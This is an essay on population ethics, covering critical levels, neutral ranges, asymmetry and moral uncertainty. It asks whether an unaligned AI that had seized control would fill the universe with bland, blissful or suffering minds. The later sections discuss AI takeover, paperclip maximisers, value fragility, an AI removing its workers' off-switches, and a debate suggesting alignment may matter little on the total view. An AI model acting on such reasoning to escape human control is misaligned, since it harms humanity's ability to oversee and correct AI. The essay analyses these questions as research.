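People often want to go on living for reasons unrelated to how good life is for them. A man in constant pain may be terrified of dying, or hope for a cure that will never come. A mother may endure years of misery to see her daughter grow up. If people like these say that life at 1 out of 10 is worth continuing, the neutral level looks lower than it is. Samuelsson and colleagues asked people to disregard effects on others, but doubt that everyone managed to. Some people may also have imagined a bad year instead of a bad lifetime.

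Comparisons with death can also mislead in the opposite direction. A healthy woman who imagines falling from 8 to 2 imagines losing her job, her friends and her plans. She may reject life at 2 because of those losses, but someone who had always been at 2 would have no such losses to mourn, and neither would Dot, who has never had a better life.

Most of these questions are also about going on living, while a decision to create a population is about starting lives. Benatar argued that a life could be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Someone who agrees with him could accept every answer in the surveys and still think the neutral level for new lives is much higher.

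### Could the answers apply to Dot?

The value of a life is *w* − *z*, and a survey can at most estimate *z* in the units its respondents use. To apply a neutral score of 2 to Dot, we would also have to find *w*, her place on the human scale. She might rate her life a 10, because she has everything she wants and has never imagined anything better. A human might rate it a 1. Dot and the human have few experiences in common that we could use to match their numbers, unlike two humans with different rating habits.

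How much this matters depends on what well-being is. If it is life satisfaction, Dot may have no score at all, since she never thinks about her life as a whole. A hedonist doesn't need to put her on the human scale to know whether her life is good, because the hedonic zero is the same for every mind. If Dot's life is always faintly pleasant, it is above zero wherever humans put the neutral score for their own lives. But the hedonist would need some other way to find out whether a mind so unlike ours feels pleasure at all.

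## Could there be a neutral range, or a higher bar for adding lives?

Even if Dot does feel pleasure and her life is good for her, it doesn't follow that creating her makes the world better. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, separates what is good for a person from what makes the world better. On the total view, every life that is good for the person living it also improves the world. Someone who rejects this view can agree that a trillion people like Dot would all have good lives and still deny that their existence would make the world better.

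### A higher bar

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend views on which a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above a critical level, *c*. The value of a population is then

*V* = *N*(*w* − *c*)

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, treat the total view as the special case in which the critical level is zero. They note that defenders of critical levels generally set them above zero.

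Let the neutral level be 0 and the critical level 2. World Z, with its trillion bland lives at level 1, is worth 10¹² × (1 − 2) = −10¹², and World A is worth 9.8 × 10¹¹. These totals are the same as when the neutral level was 2, but in that case each bland life was bad for the person living it. Now all trillion people in World Z have lives worth living, and yet an empty universe would be better.

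A critical level is attractive because it weakens the repugnant conclusion. A large enough population can still be better than World A, but only if its members' lives are above 2. Parfit thought this conclusion would be much less repugnant if lives at the critical level were reasonably good, as Broome supposes.

The trouble lies below the bar. Suppose we must add either a thousand people who live in torment at −900 or a million people with bland lives at 1, and neither choice affects anyone else. The two additions are worth

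1,000 × (−900 − 2) = −902,000

1,000,000 × (1 − 2) = −1,000,000

so it is better to add the people in torment. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion. It resembles the negative repugnant conclusion, but there the many lives were at least slightly bad for the people living them. Here the thousand people suffer so that a million contented people will not exist. With the critical level at 2, it takes 903 bland lives to outweigh one life of torment. If we raise it to 10, so that only fairly good lives improve the world, it takes just 102.

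Parfit thought the name "sadistic conclusion" unfair, because people who accept this view would regret the existence of anyone in torment. But he also wrote that he could not see how it could be true. We can avoid the sadistic conclusion by lowering the critical level to 0, but that brings back the repugnant conclusion.

Another option is to keep the bar but say that lives between 0 and 2 add no value, instead of lowering the world's value. Parfit calls this the Neutral Critical View, and he calls the view that such lives lower the world's value the Negative Critical View. On the Neutral Critical View, World Z is worth 0 however many people it contains, and a million bland lives are never worse than a thousand lives of torment. But if a life has no value at either 1.9 or 0.1, it is no worse for a trillion people to live at 0.1 than at 1.9. Parfit suggests calling this the Callous Conclusion.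 The Neutral Critical View also implies that if better music raised everyone in World Z from 1 to 1.5, the world would be no better. On the Negative Critical View, the music would still be worth 5 × 10¹¹, because *c* cancels out just as *z* did.

### Making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Many prospective parents seem to think this way. A couple deciding whether to have a second child may worry about money, sleep and how their first child will react, without thinking that the new child's happiness would make the world better. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, adding someone with a terrible life makes the world worse and adding someone with a wonderful life may make it better, but there is a neutral range of wellbeing in between where adding a person does neither.

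People who believe in a neutral range have to say that if a new person's life falls within it, the worlds with and without that person are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. To see why they can't be equally good, suppose that levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range, and that adding a boy called Cain at either level leaves the world exactly as good as before. The world with Cain at 1 would then be exactly as good as the world with Cain at 3. But the world with Cain at 3 is better, because it is better for Cain and nobody else is affected.

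Broome found the intuition very attractive, but he gave it up because he thought such neutrality would be "greedy", meaning that a neutral addition could cancel out a loss to someone else. Rabinowicz illustrates the problem with Adam at level 3 and Eve at level 4. Cain's birth would lower Eve to 3, and Cain would also be at 3. A loss for Eve plus a neutral addition should make the world worse. But the world with everyone at 3 is better than one in which Adam stays at 3, Eve stays at 4 and Cain is at 1, because it has a higher total, shared more equally. If the childless world were better than the world with everyone at 3, it would also be better than the world with Cain at 1. It isn't, because 1 is in the neutral range and Cain's birth there affects nobody else. So the world with everyone at 3 isn't worse than the childless world, even though Eve has lost a point.

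The same argument implies that adding more people can make up for larger losses. For example, it implies that the world does not become worse if Adam falls from 30 to 3 and Eve from 40 to 3, but a hundred children come into existence at 3. Rabinowicz thinks one could resist the argument here. It relies on the claim that it is better for all the children to be at 3 than at 1, even though each child gains only 2 points while their parents lose 27 and 37.

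Broome prefers to say that there is only one neutral level for adding people, but that its location is vague. Rabinowicz replies that vagueness is just as greedy. If the level is 1, the childless couple are worth 29 + 39 = 68 and the large family is worth 102 × 2 = 204. If the level is 3, the couple are worth 64 and the family 0. When the level could be either, it is indeterminate which world is better. Broome finds it incredible that global warming might not be bad overall because it would also cause many extra people to exist. But on his own view it would be indeterminate whether global warming was bad overall, which is hardly easier to believe.

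A bland future shows how much the greed matters. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 2, and World Z has two trillion people instead of one trillion. Measured from 0, World Z is worth 2 × 10¹², twice as much as World A. Measured from 2, it is worth −2 × 10¹². Neither world is therefore better, so we don't have to say that the larger World Z is better than World A, but we also can't say that it is worse.

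Narrowing the range doesn't help much when there are so many people. With a range of 0.9 to 1.1, the value of the original World Z still varies from 10¹¹ to −10¹¹, a difference worth about two billion excellent lives. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, argues that one version of the view, on which a world with an extra person is roughly equal to a world without them, can answer Broome's complaint that the range is too wide. But even a small range, multiplied by a trillion people, is enough to cancel an enormous loss.

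### Is greedy neutrality so bad?

Rabinowicz replies that Broome has changed the meaning of "neutral". A neutral addition makes the world neither better nor worse by itself, but it doesn't follow that we can ignore it when something else changes too. The logic seems right, but it may disappoint the couple who hoped to leave the child's well-being out of their deliberations, since the child's well-being affects what they can conclude about every other harm and benefit.

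Broome also finds it suspicious to call two worlds incommensurate when they differ only by one extra person, since familiar examples involve a clash between different values, as when Sartre's student must choose between his country and his family. Rabinowicz responds that one thing is better than another only if we are required to prefer it, and that sometimes we are permitted to prefer either. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 2, one person may set the bar at 0.5 and prefer World Z to an empty universe, while another may set it at 1.5 and prefer the empty universe. A third may have no preference, and none of them is making a mistake. This explains what it means for the two futures to be incommensurate, but someone who thinks Dot's life is plainly good will ask why we are permitted to prefer a universe without her.

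Broome also argues that because we probably can't say exactly where the neutral range ends, no level is clearly inside it. His argument assumes that if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it must also be indeterminate whether the first is worse. Rabinowicz answers with an example from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is a better speaker, and it is indeterminate whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but she is definitely not the worse one. Similarly, it could be indeterminate whether adding someone near the top of the range makes the world better, but definite that it doesn't make the world worse.

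The sadistic conclusion also survives in a weaker form. Measured from 0, a million bland lives are worth 1,000,000 and a thousand lives of torment are worth −900,000. Measured from 2, the bland lives are worth less than the lives of torment, as we saw. So on a view with a neutral range from 0 to 2, adding the tormented people is not worse than adding the people with bland lives. Gustafsson (2019), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, calls this the Weak Sadistic Conclusion. He tries to avoid it by classifying lives in the range as undistinguished, a fourth category besides good, bad and neutral. His view then doesn't imply that creating people in torment is no worse than creating people with good lives.

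Rabinowicz similarly suggests that some lives may be neither better nor worse for their owners than never existing, but not exactly as good either. If these lives fill the whole neutral range, every life that is good for its owner improves the world. No such life is only marginally better than a bad one, because the neutral range lies between them. This makes the repugnant conclusion much less repugnant, but Rabinowicz accepts that any number of terrible lives would be incommensurate with a large enough number of lives in the range. He discusses the "worrisome implications" of the approach in a later chapter. In a correction to his own paper, Gustafsson says that the corresponding result for undistinguished lives shouldn't seem strange or repugnant.

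Calling a life undistinguished seems less strange for some lives than for others. If a life mixes ecstasy with agony, we might well be unable to say whether it is better than nothing. Dot's life contains faint pleasure and nothing bad, so to call it undistinguished we would need a reason to deny that faint pleasure makes a life good.

### Goods that muzak and potatoes can't match

Parfit preferred to accept that bland lives are good. On what he called the Simple View, each person's existence makes the world in one way better if their life is worth living, and the value of extra lives never diminishes. World Z is then better than an empty universe, and doubling its population makes it better still. But Parfit also held that many lives of high quality are better than any number of lives that are, in certain ways, much less good. On this lexical view, World Z remains worse than World A however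 many people it contains, even though adding people increases its value without limit.

This sounds contradictory if we picture values as points on a line, because a total that grows without limit must eventually pass any fixed point. Parfit replies that we shouldn't picture values that way. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein was clearly a greater genius than many bad composers, but we can't place Bach and Einstein on one scale and find them precisely equal.

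Parfit uses the same idea to answer a well-known objection. Imagine some human beings who stop developing at 12, others who stop at 11, and so on down to those who remain newborn babies. If many of the best adult lives are better than any number of babies' lives, then at some age, stopping slightly earlier must apparently make lives so much less valuable that no increase in numbers could make up for it, yet no age seems to have this effect. Parfit answers that neighbouring populations may be only imprecisely comparable. For example, being a doctor may be neither better nor worse for you than being a writer, and the same may be true if you would be a slightly less successful writer, even though being the more successful writer is better. Similarly, the top of the series could be better than the bottom without any single step making a decisive difference.

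Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, thinks this might work if people lose the best things in life as welfare falls. But he doesn't see why the people with the lowest welfare couldn't have just as many of these things, along with much more pain. His doubt doesn't apply to World Z, where nobody is in pain and the best things in life are gone.

Fanciullo raises a different problem with his minute-long lives of ecstasy. These lives differ from those in World A in length, not quality, so we can compare them precisely, and Parfit must accept that enough minutes of ecstasy would be better than World A. Parfit found this much less repugnant because some of the best things in life would still exist. Fanciullo argues, however, that a slightly revised version is almost identical to the original repugnant conclusion.

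The lexical view also has a drawback when the number of people stays the same. Parfit imagines a world in which *N* people live at 200 and a million times as many live at 1, and another in which all of them live at 2. The second world has almost twice as much well-being, and it is shared equally. Parfit still thinks it is worse, because it has no art, science or deep friendships. He allows that we might be required to choose it for the sake of the people whose lives it would improve. This makes his view more humane, but it means that we sometimes ought to make the world worse.

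Nebel extends the lexical approach to bad lives. Using his two numbers, a horrible life can have a negative number for important things, while a life that only just fails to be worth living has zero for important things and a negative number for trivial ones. No quantity of slightly bad lives is then as bad as one horrible life, so this approach also avoids the negative repugnant conclusion. But if everyone in World Z has a single brief friendship, and that gives each of them a tiny amount of an important good, enough of them would again outweigh World A. Nebel replies that some important goods may not come in tiny amounts. A life might have to be sufficiently meaningful or autonomous before it counts as having those goods at all.

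### Counting only the bad lives

Some people think that bad lives make the world worse but good lives don't make it better. Narveson first discussed this idea in 1967, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan named it the Asymmetry in 1981. It concerns whole lives, unlike Benatar's asymmetry, which concerned pleasure and pain.

Narveson defended it by pointing out that a miserable child can justifiably complain about being created, but if we don't create a happy child, there is no child to complain. Timothy Sprigge answered that if we do create the happy child, that child has a reason to be grateful. Narveson's argument doesn't explain why complaints should count and gratitude should not.

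On this view, World Z and World A are both worth 0, the same as an empty universe. But this holds only if every life in them is worth living. Suppose that one person in a million in World Z is in torment at −900. That is a million people, so World Z is worth −9 × 10⁸ on the asymmetry, which is worse than an empty universe. On the total view, it would still be worth about 9.99 × 10¹¹.

Nils Holtug objects that the asymmetry would require the last people on Earth to let humanity die out, even if they could have billions of happy descendants, because a few of those descendants would be miserable. He suggests a weaker asymmetry, on which it is more important to avoid creating a person at −*n* than to create one at +*n*. If bad lives count double, World Z with its million tormented people is still worth about 9.98 × 10¹¹.

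Someone could also hold that good lives can make up for bad ones but can never make a world better than an empty one. World Z would then be worth 0 again. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his earlier paper arguing that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

### Betting on several theories at once

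In *Population axiology*, Greaves finds that every existing theory faces objections that are at least initially serious. Such objections are unavoidable, because several proofs show that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems compelling. In her view, choosing a theory appears to mean choosing which intuition to give up. Anyone deciding about a bland future will therefore be unsure which theory is right.

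A person who follows the theory she thinks most likely may give that theory a probability of only 10%. She could then choose something that she is 90% sure is much worse than the alternative. Greaves and Ord instead examine a method that treats uncertainty about theories like uncertainty about facts, and ranks options by their expected value across the theories.

On this method, a theory has more influence when the choice matters more according to that theory, and large populations matter enormously on the total view. If ten billion people have an average well-being of 50, adding one person with a well-being of 1 raises the total by 1 but lowers the average by only about five billionths. If someone has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and a point of value means the same on both, the gain is still about two million times as large as the loss after weighting by credence.

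Greaves and Ord apply the method to human extinction. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that the risk of imminent extinction would fall by one in 100,000 if everyone alive today gave up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice's net gain on the total view is 99 times its net loss on a view that counts only people who already exist. On this method, someone should therefore favour the sacrifice if they think the total view is even about 1% as likely as the other view.

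These calculations assume that the future people have fairly good lives. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that the result could reverse if those lives were "rather mediocre", because large populations also matter enormously on critical-level views. Someone who is unsure about the critical level should use the probability-weighted average of the possible levels, as with an uncertain neutral level.

For example, suppose a woman gives the total view 40%, a critical-level view 10%, and the asymmetry 50%. World Z contains no bad lives, so the asymmetry has no effect on her calculation. If the critical-level view sets the bar at 4, she should act as though she were 50% confident in a critical level of 0.8. The expected value of World Z is then

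0.5 × 10¹² × (1 − 0.8) = 10¹¹

If the view sets the bar at 6, her effective critical level is 1.2 and the expected value is −10¹¹. The future goes from very good to very bad in expectation, even though she gives this theory only 10% credence. The same change lowers the expected value of World A by less than half a per cent. When she combines the theories, her verdict on excellent lives is firm, but small changes in her opinions can reverse her verdict on bland lives.

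The asymmetry may also be harder to outweigh than Greaves and Ord suggest. They say that a theory can avoid being outweighed by the total view in cases like human extinction only if it favours the risky option more and more strongly as the possible future population grows, and they doubt that any serious theory does. But the asymmetry does this if some fixed share of future people have bad lives. Suppose that in a mostly bland future, 99 people in every hundred have lives worth 1 and one has a life worth −50. Each hundred people are worth +49 on the total view and −50 on the asymmetry. If we give the two views equal credence, this future is slightly worse than nothing, and adding more people in the same proportions makes it worse.

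Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which some outcomes are incommensurate, so their method doesn't show how much weight to give a neutral range.

Greaves and Ord also say it would not be unreasonable to reject their method, because it lets even a tiny probability that the total view or a critical-level view is true outweigh everything else if the population is large enough. They compare this to a mugger who promises any reward you like in exchange for your wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. But this example doesn't stop us from insuring our houses against unlikely losses. Greaves and Ord think the total view and critical-level views are likely enough to be true, perhaps at least 1%, for most practical cases to resemble insurance. That defence is weaker for a bland population, which can be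 imagined as large as one likes, just as the mugger's reward can.

### Do the theories share a unit?

The main objection is that there may be no way to compare a point of value on one theory with a point on another. Greaves and Ord consider four people with an average well-being of 50 and sixteen people with an average of 25. Moving from the smaller population to the larger one raises the total from 200 to 400 but halves the average. If the total and average views are equally likely to be true, the larger population wins, because the gain of 200 in the total outweighs the loss of 25 in the average. But the average view doesn't require us to score the populations as 50 and 25. We could just as well score them as 50 million and 25 million, and then the smaller population wins easily.

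Greaves and Ord describe several ways to fix the exchange rate between theories. If two theories agree about some cases, we can use those cases to match their units. For instance, the total view and a view that counts only existing people can agree about how good it is to cure someone who is now ill. We could also rescale each theory so that the difference between the best and worst options is the same for all of them. Or we could suppose that theories share a common scale from the start. Two versions of the average view could then rank every population in the same way but differ in how large they take the differences in value to be.

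The choice of method can change the verdict on a bland future. Suppose the only options are World Z and an empty universe, and we give each theory the same difference in value between its best and worst options. The number of people then no longer matters, and each theory that ranks one option above the other has influence in proportion to its probability. The woman who put the higher critical level at 6 now has 40% of her credence in favour of World Z and 10% against it, while the asymmetry favours neither option. She should therefore create World Z, whereas under the previous method she should not.

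The total view and critical-level views agree about every change that leaves the number of people the same, so the first way of matching units seems more natural for them. The objection is therefore much more serious for comparisons with the average view or the asymmetry than for uncertainty about where to put the critical level.

The table compares the theories using a neutral level of 0, bland lives at 1, a critical level of 2 and a neutral range from 0 to 2. In the third column, the bland population can be as large as we like.

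| Theory | Bland future compared with an empty universe | Huge bland future compared with World A | What its defenders must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | better | better | the repugnant conclusion |
| Average view | better, if an empty universe counts as 0 | worse | adding people in agony can improve a world of worse agony |
| Negative Critical View | worse | worse | the sadistic conclusion |
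| Neutral Critical View | equally good | worse | the Callous Conclusion |
| Neutral range | incommensurate | incommensurate | adding people can cancel great losses to others |
| Vague neutral level | indeterminate | indeterminate | it can be indeterminate whether great losses make the world worse |
| Lexical view | better | worse | keeping the best things in life can matter more than helping a million times as many people |
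| Asymmetry | equally good, or worse if any life is bad | equally good, or worse if any bland future life is bad | a few bad lives can be a reason to let humanity die out |

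## Would an unaligned AI create sentient beings with bland lives?

The bland future in the table is hypothetical. An AI that had taken control would produce one only if it created vast numbers of sentient minds, and only if those minds felt faint pleasure and hardly any pain. It helps to ask separately whether there would be sentient minds, what they would feel, and whether anyone would be trying to make their lives good. An AI might build sentient workers even if it had no interest in feelings. If it valued pleasure, it would have no reason to create only faint pleasure.

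### Would there be sentient minds?

The stock example of an unaligned AI is the paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that even a civilisation of paperclip makers could be conscious and take satisfaction in each new paperclip. He didn't think this was much stranger than a man taking satisfaction in a luxury watch. In his view, an AI could enjoy achieving its goals even though they may look arbitrary to us.

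Barnett also doubted that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lines, it is probably not a freak accident. He added that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and that a machine could process information in the same way. On global workspace theory, for example, a mind is conscious of something when information about it is available to many parts of the mind at once.

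Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expect few conscious minds or none. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the book, they point out that the chess computer Deep Blue played very well without consciousness, and would not have played better if it had run on pleasure and pain. They guess that a superintelligence could likewise run the universe efficiently without feeling anything. If some deep kind of thinking requires consciousness, they doubt that an AI would devote most of its matter and energy to that thinking. An AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if this served its goals.

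Neither side has much evidence. Octopuses and humans both evolved as animals with bodies to keep alive, so they are weak evidence about a mind that engineers built in another way, and Deep Blue could only play chess, which makes it a poor guide to a mind that can do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares call their own view a guess. But they have a good reply to anyone who assumes that machines must think as we do. They recall that some enthusiasts in the 2000s and 2010s wrongly insisted that the only realistic way to build an AI was to scan a human brain neuron by neuron.

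There could also be many conscious minds even if they were a small fraction of all the minds an AI ran. Suppose an AI has enough energy to run 10¹⁸ minds, and only one in a million of them needs to be conscious. It would then run 10¹² conscious minds, as many as there are people in World Z.

Whether an unaligned AI would create sentient beings matters less on some theories of well-being. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that an AI might have well-being without being conscious. If satisfying desires is good even when nobody feels the satisfaction, a universe of unconscious paperclip makers might be good too. But it would not be a universe of muzak and potatoes, because nobody in it would experience anything.

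### Would anyone be trying to make it good?

Barnett used his view of consciousness to question whether people who accept the total view should care much about aligning AI with human preferences. On the total view, human preferences have no special weight. If conscious AIs replaced us and got what they wanted, total well-being might be as high as under human control, or higher. He tentatively concluded that, on the total view, the value of alignment work is uncertain and plausibly near neutral, though he thought it was much more clearly good for the people alive today.

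Barnett thought the more plausible objection was that at least some humans would fill the universe with happy beings on purpose, but still found it weak. Few people hold the total view, and most animals that humans breed exist because we want to eat them. Many people would also rather preserve wild places than cover them with computers running happy minds. AIs trained on human writing would pick up our moral concepts, and some might care more about total happiness than we do.

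Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagreed in a reply to Barnett. He expects nearly all the value of the future, as the total view measures it, to come from someone deliberately trying to create it, and very little to come from feelings that workers happen to have while producing other things. For example, suppose an AI uses 99% of its computing power on workers whose minds yield 1 point of well-being per unit of computing power, and 1% on minds carefully designed to have wonderful lives, which yield 1,000 points per unit. For every 100 units, the workers contribute 99 points and the designed minds contribute 1,000.

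Barnett objected that pleasure counts the same whether an AI selfishly produces it for itself or kindly produces it for another AI. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create others, so far fewer beings would exist. He also thought that current training methods would probably give AIs preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences. He added that even if two civilisations tried to create good experiences, they might disagree so much about which experiences are best that one's efforts would easily be worth a hundred times less by the other's standards.

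They also disagreed about what humans would do. Greenblatt expects thoughtful people who reflect for a long time to reach values fairly close to his own, and he expects AIs' values to end up less close. Another participant found it strange to bet on AIs whose values we don't know when we know that at least some humans hold the total view. Barnett can reply that a few such humans might control very little. Greenblatt suggested that they could buy most of the computing power cheaply if everyone else preferred to compete for status by owning land on Earth or the best-looking stars, but nobody has sold these goods yet, so their relative prices are a guess.

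In 2018, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had made a point like Greenblatt's in a comment under his own essay on which unaligned AIs would make good successors to humanity. He imagined an AI that wants certain objects to exist, and supposed that these objects turn out to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He thought even this would probably not produce a morally relevant amount of good experience, "because no one is optimizing for it".

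His claim is convincing if the comparison is with a future that someone has optimised. A trillion lives at level 1 are worth only a thousandth as much as a trillion lives at level 1,000, but they may still be far better than nothing. So Greenblatt and Christiano give us a reason to think that accidental minds would miss out on most of the possible happiness, but such minds could still have bland lives. To find out whether they would, we need to know what minds experience when nobody cares how they feel.

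### What if an AI's values lacked only boredom?

An AI might also create sentient minds on purpose, because its values are close to human values but don't quite match them. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that such a future could still be nearly worthless. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether anyone has really done either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them.

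Yudkowsky argues that boredom as we know it is an accident of evolution, so an intelligent being need not get bored. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with different odds should try several, then keep playing the one that pays best. An efficient AI would also explore, but once it had searched enough, it would spend most of its time repeating whatever worked best. An online critic replied that nearly any intelligent agent would need something like boredom, since getting stuck in a loop would stop it from reaching its goals. This seems right about an AI looking for better ways to mine gold, but it doesn't follow that the AI would want variety for its own sake or give its workers varied lives.

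Yudkowsky says the future without human values would probably look "dull", but the lives in it need not be as bland as muzak and potatoes. A mind that replays its best experience forever feels intense pleasure and is never bored, so its life looks monotonous only from outside. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same about a universe filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as it can. They think this would be a tragedy compared with a future of people who care for one another and live full lives. A hedonist who holds the total view may think it close to the best future possible. The two sides disagree about whether repetition destroys the value of bliss, whereas our question about Dot was whether faint pleasure has any value.

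Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), doubts that the argument works for every small difference in values. Some of his friends are quite happy with repeated bliss or with experience machines, which give people pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would be little better than paperclip maximisers. If small differences in values are so dangerous, Carlsmith asks, why should we trust other people with the future, or even ourselves after a book has slightly changed our minds? He thinks plenty of humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, which suggests that value is not always so fragile.

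Carlsmith also credits the researcher Katja Grace with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are a special case, because each one removes an entire value, such as boredom or consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention that it has nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on photographs makes other kinds of mistakes, and its faces usually look very much like faces. She thinks values that an AI learned from examples might go wrong in equally mild ways. She also thinks the usual argument assumes that one AI takes over suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AIs gained influence slowly, people might have time to correct them.

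A little algebra makes it clearer what would count as a small mistake. Let *U*(*x*) be the true value of a future *x*, and let *V*(*x*) be the value that the AI gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than *e*. If *u* is the truly best future and *v* is the AI's favourite, then

*U*(*v*) ≥ *V*(*v*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*u*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*u*) − 2*e*

The middle step holds because the AI values *v* at least as highly as *u*. If the best future is worth 1,000 and the AI's valuations are never off by more than 5, its favourite is worth at least 990, however powerful the AI is. But an AI that lacks boredom may give endless repetition a value of 1,000 when Yudkowsky would give it nearly 0. This mistake takes only a few words to describe, but it makes *e* about 1,000, so the guarantee is useless.

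Fragility is therefore a danger when an AI's values agree with ours in familiar cases but differ enormously in some unfamiliar one, because a powerful AI can search for that case and bring it about. Nobody knows whether machine learning would produce errors of this kind. If Grace is right that the errors would be mild, the minds an AI created on purpose would have good and varied lives. If Yudkowsky is right, they might have ecstatic and repetitive lives, or there might be no minds at all. Neither case would naturally lead to bland lives, since an AI that aimed at pleasure would try to increase it.

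### Would the workers suffer?

Bland lives seem more likely for minds that an AI creates as tools, but those minds might suffer instead. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, in a 2017 paper on the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, observed that something like pain exists in a wide variety of animals. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2004 that we should consider all vertebrates capable of feeling pain. Sotala and Gloor inferred that pain may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage and mistakes. A superintelligence that needed millions of robots or computer programs to work for it might make them able to feel pain for the same reason.

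Humans evolved to feel sympathy for one another partly because they had to live together. A single AI with no rivals might have no such need, so it might have no sympathy to stop it from hurting its workers. Sotala and Gloor also considered an AI taught to care only about humans, which might treat us kindly while ignoring the suffering of its own programs. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could easily run immense numbers of suffering programs by accident, but they might be much less common if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

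Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, made a similar point in a 2018 comment on Christiano's essay. He wrote that a paperclip maximiser could be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, depending partly on whether its subroutines suffered. He was even more worried about an AI whose only goal was to preserve the human species. The person he was answering thought such an AI would keep people unconscious in containers, since suffering people might try to kill themselves.

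The way humans treat farm animals supports Sotala and Gloor's view. Animal farming is the largest existing case of one species creating sentient beings for its own purposes, and a hen in a crowded cage feels pain. But farmers have to use animals that already evolved to feel pain, whereas an AI could design its workers from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the most efficient minds would use pleasure and pain. If they are right, the workers would neither suffer nor feel the faint pleasure of a bland life.

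Suppose the workers do have feelings that guide their behaviour. A worker then needs to feel better when it does well than when it does badly, but its feelings could lie anywhere in relation to zero. One worker might feel +3 when it succeeds and +1 when it fails, while another might feel −1 when it succeeds and −3 when it fails. Both have the same reason to do well, because the difference is 2 points for each.

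*Against Against Boredom*, a forum post, applies this idea to an agent whose feelings track how fast things are improving. Once the agent reaches a peak and nothing can improve, its feelings would depend on any constant its designer had added to the signal that guides it. With no constant, it would presumably feel nothing. A positive constant would make its unchanging existence endless bliss, and a negative one would make it endless suffering. The post suggests that evolution gave humans a negative constant, and that this is why we find monotony so unpleasant.

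To see why the constant need not affect behaviour, suppose a worker receives rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on over *T* hours, and an engineer adds *c* to each of them. The total becomes

(*r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ) + *cT*

where *r*ₜ is the reward in the last hour. If every plan open to the worker takes the same number of hours, *cT* is the same for all of them, and the worker will choose the same plan as before. This is the same reason why the neutral level drops out when we compare populations of equal size.

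The constant does matter if the worker can switch itself off. It would quit with rewards of −2 an hour and carry on with +2. An AI that needed reliable workers might therefore give them slightly positive rewards, which is perhaps the best argument for expecting bland lives. But it could keep them working more simply by removing the switch. We also don't know that a mind's feelings would follow its reward signal, or that a larger reward would feel better. If both were true, an indifferent AI could set *c* anywhere without the switch, and a faintly pleasant level would be only one of many that worked.

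Even a largely bland future could be very bad because of a few workers. Take World Z, with the neutral level at 0 and bland lives at 1, and suppose that a share *s* of its people are instead in torment at −900. On the total view, the good and bad cancel when

(1 − *s*) × 1 = *s* × 900

which gives *s* = 1/901, or about 0.11%. If an AI's factories tormented one worker in five hundred and left the rest mildly content, the whole future would be worse than nothing. Someone who predicts a bland future therefore needs to rule out even rare agony, which is hard to do for a system run by an AI that doesn't care about it.

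### Do present AI systems have a zero point?

Researchers have begun to look for something like pleasure and pain in large language models. The most relevant study is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, who looked for a zero point between good and bad experiences. They studied "functional wellbeing", their term for behaviour that would be a sign of good or bad welfare in a being that clearly had moral status. The Center for AI Safety says the tests covered 56 models. In some tests, the models rated emotions such as happiness and calmness from 1 to 7, and in others they chose between experiences.

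*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such research, explains that Ren and colleagues gave each option an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for a model's choices being inconsistent. In the standard version of this approach, the probability that a model prefers option A to option B is

*P* = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If A and B have the same average value, *P* is one half. Only the difference between the averages appears in the formula, so adding 5 to all of them would not change any prediction. Choices between pairs of experiences can therefore show which of them a model prefers, but not whether it would rather have neither. Ren and colleagues needed a further technique to find zero. They also gave models a way to stop a conversation, and found that models tended to use it when their measured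 wellbeing was low.

The table gives some of the Center for AI Safety's scores, measured from that zero.

| What happens in the conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Creative or intellectual work | +1.32 |
| Writing or fixing code | +0.70 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
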